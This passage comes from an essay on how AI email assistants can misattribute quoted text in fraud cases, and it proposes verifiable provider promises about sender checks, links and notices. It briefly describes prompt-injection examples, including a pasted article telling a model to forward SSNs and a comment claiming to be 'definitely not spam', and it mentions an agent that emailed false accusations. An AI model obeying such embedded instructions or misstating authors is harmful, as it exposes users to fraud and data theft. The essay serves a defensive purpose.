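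This caution also puts honest quotations at a disadvantage. If the manager did write the reply, the clerk still gets the same cautious sentence, unless the software finds the original in the company's archive.

### Each statement links to its passage

Code can guarantee that every attributed statement links to text the reader can see. It can also require any amount or date in the statement to appear in the linked passage. That test would have caught Gibney's hidden invoice total, because €46,200 appeared nowhere in the visible email, but it would not have caught his forged thread when the false amount was visible.

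Such code can't settle whether a passage supports a statement, because that depends on meaning. It also can't easily establish that the links are complete. Slack AI's citation, for example, omitted the attacker's message.

Links also work only if readers open them, and few people in Liu and colleagues' study clicked "via" to find out what it meant. Links will mostly help someone who is already suspicious, or an investigator after the money has gone. The summary should quote a sentence as important as an approval word for word.

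### A failed or missing check means "unknown"

Code can also enforce this promise, provided the connector passes on the mail server's result. The promise matters most when someone forges the exact domain of an owner whose DMARC policy is "none", because such an email may well reach the inbox.

A failed check is different evidence from a missing one, so the assistant should say why it couldn't verify the sender. "We couldn't check this sender because supplier.example publishes no DMARC record" is no cause for alarm. "This email failed the check for supplier.example" is only slight cause for suspicion, since mailing lists and forwarding also cause legitimate messages to fail. In both cases the sender is unknown. The promise doesn't cover impersonation that passes the check.

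### Mail from an assistant carries a notice

When an agent sends mail through its provider's servers, code can add a notice that the model can't remove. Code can't add a lasting notice to text that a user copies out of a chatbot, and criminals will leave the notice out, so a missing notice wouldn't prove that a person wrote the message.

Suppose the clerk's agent, without her involvement, tells the supplier that her manager has approved the payment. A notice would warn the supplier that perhaps nobody at the company had read that statement, but it wouldn't identify who had instructed the agent. That was also unclear when Ash emailed false accusations from its own account.

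A promise to disclose an assistant's role in an email needs a threshold. If a notice appeared whenever software had corrected the grammar, most business email might soon carry one, and people would stop reading the notices. A notice would be more useful on email sent without a person pressing send. This threshold would still miss email that someone sends without reading, but software can't easily detect that.

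### The clerk's summary, corrected

For the supplier's email, which passed DMARC, the assistant could display this:

> An email from supplier.example asks for payment of an €18,000 invoice. It includes a reply under your manager's name: "I approve the payment." We don't know who wrote that reply. [Show the reply in the email]

This uses thirty words instead of the six in "Your manager approved the €18,000 payment". The clerk learns from the extra words which domain sent the request, what the supposed approval says, and that she still has to find out whether the approval is real.

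"Your manager may have approved the payment" would be shorter but worse, because it reads as a mild endorsement when the assistant has no evidence. The assistant shouldn't hint at forgery either, since the supplier may have copied a genuine reply.

If the software found the original in the company's archive, the last sentence could become "Your manager's account sent this reply on 3 November, in a thread about this invoice." That wording still attributes the reply to the account rather than to your manager, because a thief could have been using it. If the supplier's email had failed DMARC, the summary would need to begin "An email that gives supplier.example as its sender, but failed our check, asks for payment".

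A button that opens a new message to the manager would probably help more than refining the wording any further. It should take her address from the company's directory, not from the supplier's email.

### What the promises would expose in 1,000 messages

Nobody seems to have published the figures needed to estimate how many impersonations these promises would expose, so the numbers here are assumptions. Suppose the clerk's company receives 1,000 messages, of which 990 are honest and 10 are impersonations that reach an inbox, two by each of five methods. A promise "exposes" an impersonation if it makes the assistant show that the claimed identity is wrong or unconfirmed, whether or not the reader notices.

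| Method | Messages | Result of the sender check | What exposes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| False display name | 2 | Pass for the attacker's domain | Naming only the checked domain |
| Forged quotation | 2 | Pass for the sender's domain | Reporting quotations as claims |
| Exact domain forged | 2 | Fail or no result | Reporting "unknown" |
| Lookalike domain | 2 | Pass for the lookalike | Nothing |
| Stolen account | 2 | Pass for the real domain | Nothing |

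Each of the three promises exposes two impersonations, which makes six in total. The other four get through.

Suppose also that 10% of honest messages fail the check or have no result. The assistant would then mark 0.10 × 990 = 99 honest messages as unknown, along with the two forgeries. Impersonations would make up 2 of these 101 messages, or about 2%, which is twice the average rate of 1%. An assistant that treated "unknown" as "fake" would still be wrong in about 98% of these cases.

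Eight of the 899 messages that passed, or 0.9%, would be impersonations. A pass would therefore reduce the risk only from 1% to 0.9%, which is a good reason not to put a reassuring mark on every message that passes.

Notices about quotations work better if the assistant saves them for important decisions. Suppose 20 honest messages and the two forgeries quote an approval or a change of bank details. The assistant would add "We don't know who wrote that reply" to all 22, so 9% of the notices would concern a forgery. It would expose as many impersonations as "unknown" does, with about a fifth as many notices on honest mail.

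These results depend heavily on the assumptions. If only 3% of honest messages lacked a pass, the assistant would mark about 30 of them as unknown, and about 6% of the unknown messages would be impersonations. If the two people forging exact domains switched to lookalikes, as criminals tend to do when a check hinders them, the assistant would mark no impersonations as unknown but would still mark the same honest messages.

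### What providers commit to now

Google says Gemini may take steps to protect against malicious content, and it invites feedback on inaccurate responses, but neither commits Google to naming the right author.

One version of Microsoft's email security service, Defender for Office 365 Plan 2, can detect prompt injection in incoming mail and treat it as phishing before Copilot reads it (Collab365 Spaces, *Defender blocks hostile email prompts before Copilot sees them*). The filter doesn't cover files, Teams messages or web pages, and Collab365 Spaces advises companies against promising their staff blanket protection. It would probably let the clerk's email through, because a pasted approval contains no instruction to an assistant. Copilot's citations in Outlook come closer to the promise about links, although Microsoft says only that a summary may include them.

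OpenAI has published more detailed rules. The October 2025 *Model Spec*, which describes how OpenAI's models should behave, gives quoted text, attachments and tool outputs "no authority by default", though someone with authority can tell the model to follow instructions in them.

In one example, a user asks for help with an email and pastes in an article. The article ends with an instruction to search the user's mail for "SSN" (Social Security number) and forward the results to a stranger. The correct response is to draft the email and ask whether the user also wants the search and forwarding done. OpenAI concedes that when developers don't label outside text, a model can find it "extremely difficult" to distinguish malicious instructions from the developer's own.

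These rules mostly cover which instructions a model should follow, but the clerk's problem is which statements it should accept as true. A model could refuse every command in the supplier's email and still report that her manager had approved the payment. OpenAI gives a closer example, in which a comment promoting a cryptocurrency includes a note to language models that it is "definitely not spam", and the model should classify it as spam anyway. The same principle could cover "my manager wrote this", since appearing in the text doesn't make either claim true.

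On 29 October 2026, OpenAI published a new version of its Model Spec, which reorganises the rules around five values (*An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, found the chain of command "fundamentally unchanged" from the previous version, though manipulation by third parties is now one of three main sources of risk. The new version also covers how models should use memories and context from tools, according to KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026). But KIberblick also quotes OpenAI's admission that its models in use "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec", so the document is a goal and not a guarantee of how they behave.

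According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's Claude Constitution emphasises character and virtue, while OpenAI's document relies on rules of action. Good character might well lead a model to describe the quoted approval correctly, but a customer can test a specific rule about quotations more easily than a virtue.

### What the EU's disclosure rules cover

Only one of the six promises, the one about mail from an assistant, has much support in European law. Article 50 of the EU AI Act, which began to apply on 2 August 2026, distinguishes providers, which put an AI system on the market or into service under their own name, from deployers, which use one professionally. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) list impersonation and fraud among the risks the article is meant to reduce. They set out four duties. One concerns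 systems that recognise emotions or sort people by their biometric data, and the table applies the other three to the clerk.

| Duty | Who has it | Does it reach the clerk's case? |
|---|---|---|
| Tell people they are interacting with an AI system, unless this is obvious | Provider | Probably, if an agent answers the supplier by itself |
| Mark AI-generated text so that software can detect it | Provider | Perhaps, with exceptions for standard editing and for output that doesn't substantially change the input or its meaning |
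| Disclose deepfakes and AI-generated text that informs the public on matters of public interest | Deployer | No, because nobody publishes an email about an invoice |

Morgan Lewis' *EU AI Act’s Transparency Rules* (2026) explains that providers of systems already on the market before 2 August had until 2 December 2026 to comply with the marking duty. That date has passed, so the duty now covers older systems too. It also applies to providers outside the EU if people in the EU use their systems' output.

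Under the exception for unchanged meaning, a faithful summary might not need a mark, but one that turns a quotation into an approval might, because it changes the meaning. The provider wouldn't know which summaries had changed the meaning, so marking them all would be simpler. The mark is for software, and the clerk may never see it.

If the clerk sends a reply that "Help me write" drafted, Article 50 doesn't seem to require a visible notice to the supplier, because the supplier is corresponding with her and not with an AI system. The law is therefore close to the narrower version of the promise, which covers only mail sent without a person pressing send.

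The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation. When the European Commission approved their content in July, it said they would apply only after formal adoption in all languages. According to the Commission, national market surveillance authorities do most of the enforcement, while the EU's AI Office handles the systems it supervises.

These duties all concern whether a machine produced something. None requires an assistant to attribute words to the right person, so the clerk's original summary could fully comply with Article 50 and still credit her manager with the supplier's words.

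### Objections

Promises about names could make people less careful. If the clerk knows that her assistant follows strict rules about names, she may trust it more on everything else, including whether the invoice is genuine. Careful wording reduces this risk, since "sent from supplier.example" is harder to misread than a check mark. It doesn't remove the risk, because a summary that is usually right about names will be more convincing when it is wrong. Providers should therefore test the wording on people who haven't been told that the test is about fraud.

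The word "unknown" might hurt some small senders, especially those who have their own domain but no authentication records, and those who write through mailing lists. A sole trader who writes from a Gmail address would not be affected, because Google's servers automatically produce a pass for gmail.com. Anonymous sources can also use Gmail, since the check covers a domain and not a person's name.

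The effect on honest senders labelled "unknown" depends a good deal on what software does with the label. A provider could promise that it will change only how the assistant describes a sender, not whether the assistant delivers or summarises the message. But some readers will still treat "unknown" as "suspicious", and in the calculation above, 99 honest messages carry the label to expose two forgeries.

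A summary full of caveats would be useless, and people would soon skip the caveats. OpenAI's October 2025 Model Spec similarly warns that agents that ask for too many trivial confirmations could teach users to approve everything automatically. But naming a source takes only a few words, as in "the supplier says your manager approved the payment", so the assistant can do that everywhere. It can add the extra sentence about unknown authorship only when a message concerns payments, bank details or access to accounts. Those messages have to be identified, and an attacker may find wording that avoids detection. The payment software could partly make up for this by showing the notice again when the clerk enters the invoice.

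Providers also have good reason to prefer a disclaimer. Google already tells Gmail users not to attribute Gemini's suggestions to Google. Such a disclaimer takes little effort and covers every mistake, including those that a few lines of code would prevent. Providers will probably stop relying on it only under pressure, much as many domain owners published DMARC records only when mailbox providers began to require them.

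Large customers could apply that pressure by writing the promises into their contracts and testing them with four emails: one with a false display name, one that fails DMARC, one with a pasted approval and one with a hidden amount. Narrow promises also carry less legal risk than they might seem to. A provider that promises to show only the domain its server checked will keep that promise whenever its code works, but working code can't guarantee that summaries are accurate. Providers will therefore probably accept the promises about domains and unknown checks first. They are likely to resist the promise about quotations because keeping it depends partly on the model, even though it would have helped the clerk most.
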